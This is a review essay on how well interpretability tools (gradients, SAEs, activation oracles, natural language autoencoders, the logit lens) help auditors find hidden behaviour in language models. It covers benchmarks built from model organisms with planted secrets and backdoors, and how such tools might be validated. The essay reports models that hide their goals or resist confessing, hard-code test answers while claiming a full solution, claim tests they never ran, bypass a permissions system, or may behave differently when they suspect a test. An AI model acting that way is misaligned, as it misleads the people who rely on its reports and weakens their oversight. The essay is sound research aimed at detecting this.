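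The two methods that helped in every column are based on gradients. A gradient measures how much the model's preference for yes over no would change if a word of the input changed slightly. The sum of these values over the words in a field measures how much the field matters. Relevance patching refines this idea. Where explanations were missing or misleading, these methods added about three to five percentage points. The margin of error on each score is about two points, but the comparison is more reliable than that suggests because every method was tested on the same models and examples.

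The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing (which maps how features inside the model influence one another) did not reliably improve the results. Circuit tracing did slightly worse than the examples alone in two of the three columns.

The gradient methods were better at finding the right fields than at finding the exact rule. Zhong and colleagues scored the fields named in each predicted rule with F1, which penalises both missing fields and wrong ones. On models that learned no explanation, relevance patching raised F1 from 62% to 78%. On rules with four fields it raised F1 from 34% to 57%, but accuracy only from 57% to 61%, because the auditor still had to work out the cut-offs and how the tests fitted together. An auditor who wanted to know whether a model's decisions depended on logging would find the tool more useful than one would expect from the accuracy figures.

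Relevance patching also helps more when the auditor has less other evidence. With three examples, it was about ten points ahead of the examples alone when explanations were missing or misleading, and the gap narrowed as examples were added. The auditors also could not choose their inputs. If they could, they might change one field at a time and see which changes flipped the answer, which would reveal much of what a gradient does.

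Using the tools better made little difference. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours improving the auditor over 78 experiments. The auditor's final version beat relevance patching by only one or two points. The agent discarded more than 45 ideas, several of them based on SAE features, and found no new source of useful information.

### Reading the subject instead of the decision

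To find out why most of the tools failed, Zhong and colleagues turned each tool's output into an importance score for each of five fields in the car scenario. They then calculated how much of the variation in these scores depended on which field was being scored, and how much more depended on whether that field was part of the model's rule.

| Tool | Variation explained by which field it is | Further variation explained by whether the rule uses it |
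|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3% | 56% |
| Gradients | 5% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 2% |
| SAE, strongest features | 10% | 2% |
| SAE, features chosen by gradient | less than 1% | less than 1% |

A tool whose scores depend mainly on the field might rank "brand" above "interior" for every model, whether or not the model uses either. Its output would correctly show that the prompt is about cars, but an auditor could learn that by reading the prompt. The auditor needs to know how the model uses the information. By that standard, the SAE scores were no better than guessing at separating fields in the rule from fields outside it, while both gradient methods had AUROCs above 0.79.

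Zhong and colleagues see their negative results as a lower bound on the difficulty of real audits, because a tool that fails in such a simple setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one. That is reasonable for tools meant to explain decisions, but less convincing for a tool meant to detect a concept such as deception, which a model may represent more clearly than an arbitrary rule about car prices. The models are also unusual. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that the released versions had become worse at ordinary chat, and that those trained only to answer gave no reason when asked for one. They also found that half of the two-field car rules they checked depended on only one field.

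### Predicting the effects of prompt edits

Pando did not test activation oracles or NLAs. In their study of prompt edits, Karvonen and colleagues tested both, along with SAEs, on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their pipeline is called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

CHIVE starts with prompts mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots. When the investigator model flags an unexpected behaviour, it writes a yes-or-no question that another model can answer from a single reply. That question stays the same throughout the investigation, so the rates before and after each edit are comparable.

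In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named max and min. In 26 of 30 replies, it wrongly said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the parameters to a and b, it made this mistake in one of 30 replies. Removing the surrounding code made little difference, which ruled out that code as the cause.

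Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour. They labelled a claim true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by at most 15. The investigator had thought each false claim worth testing, so none was obviously silly. After filtering out vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and results that did not repeat, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

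A predictor agent then read a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also use one tool up to five times. Predictors with an activation oracle chose a passage and a question. Those with an NLA or an SAE chose up to 32 tokens at a time and received descriptions of their activations. Predictors could not edit the prompt or alter the activations, because that would have meant running the experiment instead of predicting its result.

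The researchers chose these three tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games, in which an auditor searches for a planted behaviour. If that success carried over to ordinary behaviour, the tools should have had a good chance of helping here too. The table gives AUROCs for the claims about Gemma.

| What the predictor receives | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
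| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA than without it. The tools also didn't help when the target model was Qwen3-8B, when the target wrote out its reasoning, or on the full set of 4,433 unfiltered claims about Gemma. Allowing more tool calls or more tokens made no difference. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 work overnight to improve each tool's prompts and settings, but this didn't help either. Nobody knows how high a score is possible, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, but the transcript-only scores were not close to perfect.

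Target models trained to answer the same questions about themselves did better than untrained ones, but only as well as Opus reading the transcript. Qwen3-8B predicted its own behaviour no better than a Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen, and the same was true in reverse. So there was no sign that either model could draw on private knowledge of why it behaved as it did.

### Why the tools did not help

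The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the NLA, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, but the corrections and the new errors roughly cancelled out.

In one success, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the user specified that the chatbot must answer in natural language. The NLA's descriptions never mentioned the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so the predictor concluded that specifying this would not help. It lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25, and Gemma did not change its recommendation.

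In one failure, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in its prompt. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor that used them wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. The predictor without the NLA correctly predicted that it would, on the grounds that the name appeared only in that setting.

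In both cases the NLA's output described what Gemma was writing about, and the predictor had to guess the cause. This was typical, as the output identified the edited feature as the cause of the behaviour for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they mostly repeated what the transcript showed. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction changed its AUROC by 0.001.

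The tools also made predictors more likely to say that an edit would have no effect, perhaps because the predictors took the lack of a stated link as evidence that no link existed. With the NLA, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

This helps explain why the same tools do well in auditing games. With a Taboo model, an auditor can look for any concept in the tool's output that does not appear in the text. But the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt, along with many other things that also appear in the tool's output, so the auditor needs to know which of them mattered, as in Pando.

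Karvonen and colleagues do not know whether activations lack this causal information or current tools fail to extract it. If activations lack it, a tool would have to examine the model's weights or the connections between its features. They did not test gradient-based methods, the only kind of white-box tool that helped in Pando.

### Does the result apply to real audits?

Karvonen and colleagues give reasons why these tools might do better in a real audit than in their test. Most of the behaviours they tested were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a short story. System cards discuss more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which a model may represent more distinctly. Auditors can also focus on cases where a tool's output is unusually specific or surprising, while the test averaged over all cases.

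The most important difference is between claims about what a model believes and claims about what caused its behavior. One recent system card includes the claim that a model viewed its bypass of a permissions system as legitimate. This claim is about belief, and it could be true even if the belief did not affect what the model did. A claim about cause would be that the model would not have bypassed the system if it had thought doing so was wrong. CHIVE tests only claims about cause, so a tool could fail the test and still detect beliefs accurately.

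Karvonen and colleagues point out that claims about what a model believes often imply claims about what caused its behavior. For example, finding that the model thought the bypass was legitimate is reassuring only if it would not have used the bypass without that belief. Auditors also often read the activations after the model has acted, and a model that represents its past action as deceptive may not have intended to deceive anyone when it acted.

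In a comment on the forum post *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Samuel Marks, who supervised the study, says the test was fair and the tools could have passed it, so the results made Marks less confident in them. In one case, a model had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies when the show was first on the list, but in only four when it was last. In its written reasoning, the model attributed the choice to the show's fame. A tool could have revealed that the show's position on the list affected the choice.

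But Marks expects interpretability to be most useful where a model's behaviour is hardest to study. For example, a model might refrain from seriously harming someone because it suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. Researchers could check this by making the test more realistic, but it is very hard to build a realistic test in which a model has the chance to kill someone. A model might also knowingly give an answer with flaws too subtle for people to notice.

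These are good reasons to want a working tool, but they are not evidence that the current tools work. In both situations, whatever made questioning fail would also make the tool's output hard to check. Karvonen and colleagues accept that their test is only a proxy, but they think failure on simple causes that anyone can check is a bad sign for harder ones. They would treat causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive until the tools do better.

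Some researchers defend these tools as a source of hypotheses that auditors can test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of badly translated training data. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. The NLA's explanation was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for every case, and in all ten attempts for most cases. The test was small, and someone had already noticed and described the behaviours. A tool could still help auditors find behaviours to investigate in thousands of transcripts.

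### Comparing two models

Auditors may also want to know how a new version of a model differs from the last one. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares two ways to find out, using both models' replies to 1,000 real user prompts. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, software groups similar differences, and a language model summarises the groups. The other method runs the replies through a third model and uses that model's SAE to find features that are active more often on one model's replies than on the other's.

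On new prompts, the two methods' findings were about equally accurate and applied about equally often. The simpler method described behaviour in more general terms. When one version of Gemini used more tables than another, the simpler method produced the description "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method detected more pipe and hyphen characters. In a model trained to give risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the simpler one detected that the model's average reply had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

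This study applied the SAE to the text of the replies, not to the activations of the models that wrote them. The results therefore show that an SAE has little advantage over a language model for analysing text, but not whether examining the two models' internals would have revealed more.

An interpretability tool might have helped in the third comparison, between Gemma and a version that Cywiński and colleagues trained to assume that every user is a woman. Neither method found the assumption. Few of the prompts gave the model any reason to act on it, and the model seldom did so even then, so the replies contained almost no evidence of it. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals could have revealed it. SAE descriptions succeeded in the original tests, which gives this suggestion some support, but the auditor in those tests already knew that the secret was a gender.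 The tool would be most useful to an auditor who had not thought of gender, and neither study tested that.

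## Are models with planted secrets a fair stand-in for models that hide things on their own?

Researchers can score an audit only if they know what the model was hiding, so most tests of auditing tools use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known secret. The secret usually comes from a short round of extra training on one subject. A released model that hid something would more likely have learned to do so during long and varied training, without anyone intending it. A tool might therefore be good at finding planted secrets only because of how people plant them.

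### An early test on image classifiers

*Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) tested five auditing tools on 24 image classifiers that each had a known fault. Four of the tools highlight the parts of an image that influenced the classifier's answer. The fifth, called caricatures, generates a new image that exaggerates what one layer of the classifier responds to.

They also trained 12 normal networks that differed only in their random seeds, to learn how much the pictures vary when nothing is wrong. They then scored each picture from a suspect network:

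anomaly score = (average distance from the suspect's picture to the normal networks' pictures) / (average distance between the normal networks' pictures)

A score near 1 means the picture is no more unusual than a normal one. A tool counted as detecting a fault if the suspect network's average score over 50 images was higher than every normal network's.

| Fault in training | Faulty networks | Caught by the best tool | Caught by the worst tool |
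|---|---|---|---|
| Very noisy images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Images with altered textures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Images altered to fool the network | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| A backdoor (a pixel pattern that triggers wrong answers) | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| The answer's number printed on some images | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| One class of object left out | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The tools caught nearly all the networks in the first three rows, but most of those networks were also less accurate on ordinary images, so an auditor could have found them without any pictures. The other faults affected few inputs. The tools often missed them, and no tool was reliable on all of them. Caricatures caught all six backdoors but only one of the four networks trained with printed numbers, while a tool called integrated gradients caught all four of those networks but only one backdoor.

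Integrated gradients did much better on backdoors when the image contained the trigger, separating images with the trigger from images without it with an AUROC of at least 0.94. An auditor who used it only on ordinary images would usually have missed the backdoor.

### How success varies across AuditBench

AuditBench shows a similar dependence on the choice of cases in language models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, with chat transcripts or with invented documents. They also used two kinds of training to discourage the models from confessing. The weaker kind uses only replies rewritten to remove the confession. The stronger kind also uses the original confessions, as examples of what not to write.

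The auditing agent ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools. With ordinary questioning alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The table shows how success varied with the training. The white-box column averages results from five tools: activation oracles, an SAE, the logit lens and two forms of steering.

| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | Average success over all tools | Change from adding a white-box tool |
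|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 51.3% | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | Weaker | – | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | – | Down 3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Stronger | 22.2% | Down 3.8 points |

The models in the first and last groups have the same 14 behaviours, but a researcher who tested only the first group would have concluded that interpretability tools help auditors, and one who tested only the last would have concluded that the tools hinder them.

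These averages combine tools with very different effects. Honesty steering, which is meant to make the model more honest, lowered success by 11 points in the easiest group, so the other four white-box tools must have raised it by about 11 points on average. Over all 56 models, honesty steering lowered success by 13 points. If it did about as badly on the more strongly trained models, then as one of five tools it would account for about 2.6 points of the average decline there. The other white-box tools may therefore have been nearly useless on those models, but not very harmful.

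The white-box tools may also have had an advantage on the easier models. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the tools on 12 models to save computing time. All 12 had the weaker training against confession, so the tools were never tuned for the harder cases.

The best tools overall were black-box methods in which a second model writes many varied prompts for the target. The most successful, at 58.0%, has the target continue raw text. It reached 86.6% on document-trained models with the weaker training. These models had learned from documents about their own behaviour, so they could produce something similar when continuing a text. A model that picked up a habit during ordinary training would probably have no such documents to reproduce.

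Some AuditBench models give only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent discover this, perhaps because they used generic prompts that had nothing to do with Anthropic. But when the agent had the target model write the user's messages, the target wrote as users who said they worked there, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Sheshadri and colleagues say that these messages reveal what the model was trained on. Planted secrets may therefore be unusually easy for black-box methods to find too, so we can't tell from AuditBench whether white-box or black-box methods would work better on a secret that nobody planted.

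### The tool-to-agent gap

A tool can produce useful evidence without helping the auditor, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One of their models cheats on programming problems it cannot solve by writing the expected test answers into its code and presenting this as a complete solution.

On this model, the SAE found features such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is a good clue. An auditor following it up might give the model an impossible problem with a few test cases, then check whether its code worked on any other input. The agent instead asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and didn't find the cheating.

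The same tool was more useful on a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The SAE found features about AI governance, and the agent succeeded in eight of 16 runs, up from one. These features were probably a better clue because they showed the agent which subject to ask about. With the cheating model, the agent also had to guess what the model does when a problem has no solution.

To develop tools quickly, Sheshadri and colleagues told a language model what the planted behaviour was and had it judge whether a tool's output contained evidence of that behaviour. Recognising a clue when you know the answer is much easier than working out the answer from the clue, so a tool can do well on this test and still not help an auditor.

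Agents also left useful tools unused or relied on misleading ones. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Steering models towards honesty often produced false admissions of faults, which the agents wasted time investigating. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. A more capable agent might avoid some of these mistakes, so part of the gap may come from the choice of auditor.

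Success rates may also leave out some correct discoveries. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove faults the models had before the extra training. If an agent finds one of those instead of the planted behaviour, the audit counts as a failure.

### Traces of narrow training

The clearest evidence that planted secrets are too easy to read comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 model organisms, including Taboo models, models with false beliefs and models that give bad advice. They ran each one and its original version on 10,000 pieces of text unrelated to the planted behaviour, and compared the activations at each of the first five tokens:

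average difference = average of (activation in the trained model − activation in the original model)

Both models read the same words, so the subject of each text should mostly cancel out, leaving whatever the extra training changed on every text. Minder and colleagues used tools like the logit lens to turn this difference into words. They also added it to the trained model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests.

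For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model recommended high-growth stocks. Across the types of model organism, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training.

An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been trained to do. With these clues and five questions to the models, it identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the organisms. With the clues alone, it did so for 82%. An agent without the clues reached only 39%, even with 50 questions. Both agents had more trouble with details. The agent with clues and five questions scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the agent that had only questions.

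Minder and colleagues suggest that these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the trained models' activations that lay along the difference with the corresponding part from the original model. The trained models became worse at predicting their own training data, and two of the three became better at predicting unrelated text.

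Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this sort, so an auditor looking for a behaviour that arose this way may have much less evidence to work from. Such traces may also have contributed to earlier successes, such as the open-ended audit by Karvonen and colleagues, in which the oracle also read differences between two models' activations. The ordinary chat in the training data may have weakened the traces but apparently did not remove them.

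Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the training data. Even one unrelated example for every ten about the planted belief made the traces much fainter. With equal amounts, the agent's average score no longer exceeded 2 out of 5. But the extra text also made some models learn the false belief less well, which may partly explain why it was harder to find.

### More realistic ways to plant a behaviour

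In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless behaviours in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each behaviour in up to seven ways. To separate the training method from the strength of the behaviour, they adjusted the training until the different versions of a model showed the behaviour about equally often.

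With the strength held roughly constant, mixing in unrelated text had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the behaviour substantially harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. The logit lens results tended to suggest that mixed models were harder to read, but many of these results were too weak to interpret. Mixing is therefore not a reliable way to make a model organism realistic.

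Szablewski and colleagues' most realistic method of planting a behaviour used OLMo, a model whose training data is public. One stage of OLMo's training is direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. The researchers repeated that stage with the planted behaviour worked into the data, instead of adding a separate round of training afterwards. For every behaviour, the resulting model was the hardest or second hardest to read with oracles, or very close to it.

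Szablewski and colleagues also trained new models to imitate the replies of the existing model organisms. The new models showed the behaviour about as often as the originals, but oracles identified it only 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for the originals. They suggest that this is because the new models learned from fairly natural replies and so avoided the odd style of the original training data.

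Szablewski and colleagues took the activations from prompts unrelated to the behaviour, so these low scores do not necessarily mean that the oracles would miss it when it mattered. There is no obvious reason for a model that prefers Italian food to represent Italian food while answering a question about something else. On such prompts, an oracle can find the preference only if training left a trace that is always present. A fairer test for a naturally acquired habit would also include prompts that bring it out.

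The results also do not establish a single correct level of difficulty. The ranking of the training methods by how hard their models were to read changed with the behaviour, the tool and the base model. Even a different way of producing the training data changed the scores. The models had only about a billion parameters and the behaviours were harmless, so nobody knows which version most resembles a large model that has learned to deceive.

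### Damaged models can make a tool look worse

Planting a secret can also make a test unfairly hard. In their study of how to train model organisms, Wang and colleagues argue that narrow training can damage a model in ways unrelated to its secret, and that a tool may then do badly because of the damage.

In a test of 80 Pando models that decide whether to buy a car according to a hidden rule, the released versions had 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality. They scored only 46.7% for how natural their reasoning looked. Another language model judged this by trying to tell their written reasoning on maths problems from the original model's, and a score of 100% would mean it could do no better than guess.

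Wang and colleagues then used DPO, instead of ordinary training on example answers, to make a second version of each model with the same rule. They required the new versions to follow the rule in at least 95% of cases. The new versions were closer than the first ones to the original model in general knowledge, chat quality and reasoning.

They ran nine auditing methods on both versions and compared the change in each method's accuracy with the change in the model's condition. The link was clearest for the logit lens, which became more useful for recovering a model's rule where retraining had restored more of that model's general knowledge and chat quality. Four measures of the model's condition explained a further 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens improved, beyond what the size of the rule explained.

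The logit lens was among the tools that failed in the original Pando tests, so some of that failure may have been due to the models. But this is a correlation across models, and does not show that retraining them would have made the logit lens a good tool. Most of the other methods showed no reliable link.

The study also shows that such a correlation can easily mislead. Among the released models alone, nearly every method seemed to work better on the more capable ones. This was true even of an auditor that saw only ten of the model's answers, which the model's chat quality could not have affected. Wang and colleagues found that the likely cause was the rule's complexity, because a simple rule is easier to guess and also does less damage to the model that learns it.

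Comparing two versions with the same rule removes much of this problem, but perhaps not all of it. The more complex rules often needed more forceful retraining, so complexity could still have affected how much each model changed. Audit results also varied widely between runs. Accuracy ranged from 47% to 87% in five runs on one model with the same tool, so Wang and colleagues discarded the highest and lowest of each five runs and averaged the rest.

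Results were more mixed on 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues. The logit lens again worked better on the more capable models, mainly because the DPO models were both more capable and easier to interpret with it. Activation oracles showed no such pattern, and they had done poorly on the version with DPO built into its original training. The same kind of training can therefore make a model easier to interpret with one tool and harder with another.

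Wang and colleagues also trained 163 models with biases in medical decisions, and read them with a variant of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers. The lens revealed more of the bias in models with better chat quality when the bias was racial (a correlation of 0.29), but less when it was based on gender or age (−0.40 and −0.49, respectively). As with spectrum bias in medicine, testing on unrepresentative model organisms can lead to either overestimates or underestimates of how well a tool works.

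### When no clean earlier version exists

Most tests of activation oracles also use a version of the target model without the secret, which a real auditor may not have. Researchers train the oracle on activations from this clean version, which they already have, and can then use the same oracle on many model organisms. But if a behaviour emerged gradually, or in the first stage of training, there may be no earlier version that is both clean and similar enough to use.

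In 2026, two groups tested what happens when an oracle isn't trained from a clean model. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues trained one oracle from a model that already preferred Italian food and another from a model that was already fixated on submarines. They used both oracles to examine models with each behaviour, and compared these oracles with one trained from a clean model.

Each oracle was worse than the clean one at detecting the behaviour it had started with. The Italian food oracle could still detect the submarine habit about as well as the clean oracle, and the submarine oracle could still detect the preference for Italian food. This weakness appeared regardless of how the researchers had planted the behaviour in the model being read, and also when the oracle received the difference between two models' activations.

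They repeated the test with Taboo models, training a separate oracle from each. These oracles did much worse than a clean one at naming their own model's word. They also tended to do worse on the other Taboo models, perhaps because all Taboo models keep a word secret.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports a similar blind spot, which was clearest on Taboo models that give helpful hints. On models trained to refuse, every oracle did worse and the differences between them were smaller. Another test used a model with two secret words, "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. So the failure depended on the oracle's training data, not on whether the target was generally hard to read.

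The oracles were often confident when they gave a wrong word, so an auditor could not rely on low confidence to identify wrong answers. When the researchers removed the effect of the oracle's training from some of its middle layers, the correct word became more likely again. This is further evidence that the oracle had the information and had learned not to report it.

Fornasiere and colleagues offer a simple explanation. An activation from a clean model has roughly two parts, and an activation from a model with a planted behaviour has a third:

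clean model: h = m + d

model with the behaviour: h = m + q + d

Here m is the part of the model's activations shared across prompts, d is the part that depends on the prompt, and q is the part that comes from the behaviour. An oracle learns by answering questions about the prompt, which requires it to report d but not m. If it trains on a model with the behaviour, q is also present in every example and no correct answer mentions it, so the oracle learns to ignore q as it does m. The paper presents this as an intuition, not a proof.

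The same could happen with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), because the reconstructor can supply anything that is always present, even if the description leaves it out. But the NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to audit a model with a hidden objective started as a copy of that model, and its descriptions still sometimes included the objective. The problem may be weaker in NLAs, or the objective may have varied enough between texts that describing it helped the reconstruction.

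Fornasiere and colleagues describe their experiment as a worst case because the models they started from already showed the behaviour at full strength. They did not test whether an oracle trained on an early version, in which the unwanted behaviour is still faint, could read the finished model, though a developer may have such a version. If a company reused one oracle for many versions, anything the oracle was unable to detect would also be missed in every audit. More generally, a model's training could make its internal state harder to read, and tests on model organisms without such training would not reveal the problem.

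## What would it take to validate a tool for auditing?

No collection of model organisms will resemble every model that a company might want to audit, so the first step in validating a tool is to decide which audits it is for. Regulators ask the makers of medical tests to make the same decision. In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that companies measure a test's accuracy in the intended-use population, the people doctors will use it on.

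### Accuracy for a stated use

Separate FDA guidance on pivotal studies of medical devices lists what study designers should specify: what the test detects, what it reports, how and when people use it, who operates it, and which condition and patients it is for. A claim that "NLAs work" specifies almost none of this. A usable statement might be that an AI agent will read NLA descriptions of a chat model's replies, taken from one fixed layer, to choose which transcripts staff should investigate before release.

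The same guidance distinguishes between detecting something and drawing a conclusion from it. Laboratory studies can establish that a test detects the DNA of dangerous strains of human papillomavirus, but only a clinical study can establish that a positive result predicts cervical cancer. Similarly, an activation oracle might correctly detect that a model is representing the idea of a test. An auditor would still need evidence that models represent this idea when they suspect they are being tested, and not whenever a conversation is about exams.

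The FDA also wants companies to report results separately for groups a test is not meant for. If a test is not for healthy people, its makers should not describe the share of healthy volunteers who test negative as its specificity. By the same rule, a developer could not present a tool's false-alarm rate on web pages as its rate on chat transcripts.

Researchers who review medical studies use a checklist called QUADAS, which separates risk of bias (flaws that could make a study's own result wrong) from applicability (whether the result answers the reviewers' question). *Detecting delirium in patients with acute stroke* explains that a study may lack applicability because its patients, its use of the test or its definition of the condition differ from those in the reviewers' question. An auditing benchmark could have the same three problems. Its models might have had unusually narrow training,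 its researchers might have already known which layer to read, and it might define hidden knowledge as a single secret word.

A study can have a low risk of bias but poor applicability if it selects patients carefully from the wrong group. *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning using ultra-widefield fundus imaging for retinal detachment* applies QUADAS to 11 studies of AI systems that look for detached retinas. The reviewers had serious concerns about applicability in five of them, because the patients differed from those in routine screening. Two of these five had a low risk of bias in how they selected patients.

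*QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) adds a step in which reviewers describe the ideal study before they judge the real ones. For an auditing tool, the ideal study would use large released models with secrets that arose in ordinary training and that researchers later confirmed by other means. Nobody has such a collection of models, but describing it would show what each substitute lacks.

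*Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should never call a medical prediction model "validated" without saying for whom. In one example, a model that predicts heart attacks in patients with chest pain is tested in Manchester hospitals. The results would be of limited value to a London hospital, which would need its own study. The paper calls the difference between the group studied and the group of interest a validation gap. Researchers can sometimes narrow it by giving more weight to under-represented patients, but they cannot reweight a group that the study left out. There is also always a gap in time, because doctors use a model after it was tested. This gap may matter more for auditing tools, since the next version of a language model can differ greatly from the last.

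### From a score to a conclusion

Education researchers came to a similar view of exams. In 1989 Samuel Messick described validity as a judgement about the conclusions and actions that people base on a score. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), Michael Kane (not the Kane who assessed the police drug studies) developed a method for making that judgement. Researchers write out the argument from the score to the conclusion, then look for evidence for each assumption, and they need more evidence for more ambitious conclusions.

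In one case, Claude claimed to have tested a browser game, and an NLA produced the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". To conclude that Claude knowingly made up the result, an auditor has to assume that the phrase came from the activation and not from the verbaliser's own guess, that the activation represented the missing test run as a fact about what Claude had done, and that Claude represented this before it made the claim, not only afterwards. Comparing the NLA's output with and without the real activation would test only the first assumption.

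Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects to using the word "validity" for both support for what a score means and support for using it in a particular way. An auditor could have one without the other. An NLA might correctly report that a model suspects it is being tested, but this would be a poor reason to delay a release if the suspicion didn't change the model's behaviour.

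Auditors can use the same tool to find leads, to support a claim about what a model believed, or to support a claim that a model is hiding nothing. Validating the tool for each use requires very different evidence.

### Suggesting leads

When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. They replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply in the original language, and later found such examples. These examples support the explanation whether or not the NLA's descriptions were accurate.

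A false lead wastes time but does little other harm if the auditor checks it. A miss does no harm as long as nobody takes the absence of a lead as reassurance. Suppose one lead in ten is correct and each takes two hours to check. Each finding then takes an average of 20 hours, which is worthwhile for a dangerous flaw that nobody would otherwise have found, but not for one that a careful reader could have found in an hour. The most relevant evidence is therefore the number of confirmed findings per hour with and without the tool, on the kinds of transcript that auditors investigate.

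The check also has to be independent of the tool. Agreement between an activation oracle and an NLA would be weak evidence because, as the FDA warns, two tests can agree and both be wrong.

### Claims about what a model believed

If a tool wrongly indicates that a model knew its answer was false, an auditor who reports that result makes a false accusation. The opposite error could be worse, because a developer may dismiss a real warning if the tool wrongly indicates that the model thought its action was legitimate.

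The meaning of a reading can depend on which token it comes from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how features influence an answer, supported their account that the model had relied on a sum it worked out before calling the tool. An auditor who pooled the descriptions from the whole reply might have reported that the model was deceptive.

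A study validating a tool for detecting hidden knowledge would need pairs of cases that differ only in what the model believed, or when it believed it. It would also need to establish how often a positive reading is correct when real cases are as common as they are in an audit. If real cases are rare, most positive readings can be wrong even when the tool is accurate.

The study would also need reliable labels. If no reference standard exists, the FDA recommends that researchers try to construct one independently of the new test's results, ideally before they collect samples. If they can't, it recommends that they report how often the test agrees with some other method, and not call that rate accuracy.

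The FDA also warns against rechecking only the cases in which a test and its label disagree. Suppose they agree on 90 of 100 cases, and researchers recheck the other ten and find that the test was right in six. They might report an accuracy of 96%. But if the test and the label were both wrong in nine of the 90 cases, the true accuracy would be 87%. Hollinsworth and colleagues had good reason to question their label for the maths model, on which their probe did badly. But before anyone revises a score because a label looks doubtful, they should also recheck the labels for some of the models on which the probe did well.

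### Testing a reading when nobody can observe the belief

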